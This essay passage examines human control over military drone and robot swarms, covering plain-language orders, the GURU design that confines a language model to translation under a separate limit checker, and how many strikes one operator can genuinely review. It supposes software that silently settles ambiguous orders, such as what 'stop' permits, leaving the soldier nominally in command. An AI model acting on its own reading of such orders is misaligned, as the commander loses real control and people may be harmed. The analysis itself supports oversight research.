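Suppose a soldier tells a group of drones and rovers, "Search the houses north of the square, and stop anyone who leaves with a weapon." The software then has to settle several things:

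- which houses count as north of the square
- whether a rover may enter a house with a family inside
- whether the long object a man is carrying is a rifle or a shovel
- whether "stop" means follow him, block his way or shoot

A human squad would make most of these choices from training and common sense, and ask about the rest. Software might make all of them without telling the soldier, who would then feel in command of a search that the software had largely planned. A menu is slower, but it can make some of these choices visible by having the soldier select a building, a group of robots and a permitted action.

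Giving orders in plain language can also give commanders more control. The OFFSET commander who couldn't amend a mission plan from the headset might have wanted to say, "Leave the school until last, and pull back if a crowd gathers." That order sets a priority and a limit that a menu's designers may not have anticipated. Miller's five ways to delegate, from goals to policies, are all easy to express in ordinary speech.

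The effect on the soldier's role depends on what the software does after receiving the order and before the robots move. It could highlight twelve houses on a map, mark two as occupied, and prompt the soldier to specify what "stop" allows. The soldier would then have more control than a menu allows. If the robots set off without these steps, the soldier would do little more than monitor them, like the pilot who gave only a brief patrol order.

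*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) proposes one way to keep a language model from making such choices. In this system, from the Los Angeles company MSBAI, the language model only translates what a person wants into structured records and helps people review evidence. A separate program checks each important action against fixed limits, and a trusted method, such as a physics simulation, makes the final decision. The system has coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft.

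This would work well for some of the search. A program can check that a drone's route doesn't hit a power line or cross a boundary, but no physics simulation can determine whether the man has a rifle or a shovel, or whether he is a soldier. The checks could also pass an order that breaks no limits but isn't what the soldier meant. Only the soldier can catch that mistake, and reading the interpretation before approving it takes up some of the time that speaking saved.

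### One person, many strikes

When one pilot directs several armed drones, the time available for each target depends mainly on whether the drones arrive together. Suppose a Ukrainian pilot spends three minutes lining up each of five bombers. If they arrive one after another, the raid takes fifteen minutes and every target gets the pilot's full attention. If all five arrive within the same three minutes, the pilot has 36 seconds for each target, or nine seconds if there are twenty bombers.

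RUSI mentions a 2007 study that put the most vehicles one person could control at five, and notes that controlling 100 is possible today. The higher figure is right for moving the drones, but better navigation software doesn't help a person look at twenty targets in three minutes.

Armies have good reason to strike simultaneously, because the first explosion warns everyone nearby and a large group can overwhelm defenses that would shoot down single drones. Jamming is also a reason to let software finish the attack, since a drone that loses its link near the target can't send back a picture for a human to check. Rivals may also adopt autonomous weapons first. Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?* quotes an April 2026 assessment by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

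Swarmer says that humans approve its drones' strikes, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. The protection this offers depends on what the human approves. Leaving the timing to software may change little if the operator marks a single trench that a reconnaissance drone has just filmed. But if the operator marks half a village, the software has to find the targets, and the operator is approving strikes on people nobody has looked at.

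Even when the target is a trench, soldiers may leave, medics may arrive, or someone may surrender in the minutes before a strike. Surrender is rarely an issue between a CCA and an enemy fighter at long range, but it is a normal part of ground combat, and attacking a person who has surrendered is a war crime. Someone who approves a strike five minutes in advance can't take account of a surrender that happens during those minutes.

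An army could respond by limiting how many strikes one person oversees at a time, separately from how many drones that person directs. A soldier might send out twenty drones but let only one of them attack every three minutes, while the rest circle or wait on the ground. The attack would lose much of its surprise, and the waiting drones would use up battery power. The limit would suit a raid on a depot in a town better than the defense of a position under assault, where soldiers could die during the three minutes between strikes.
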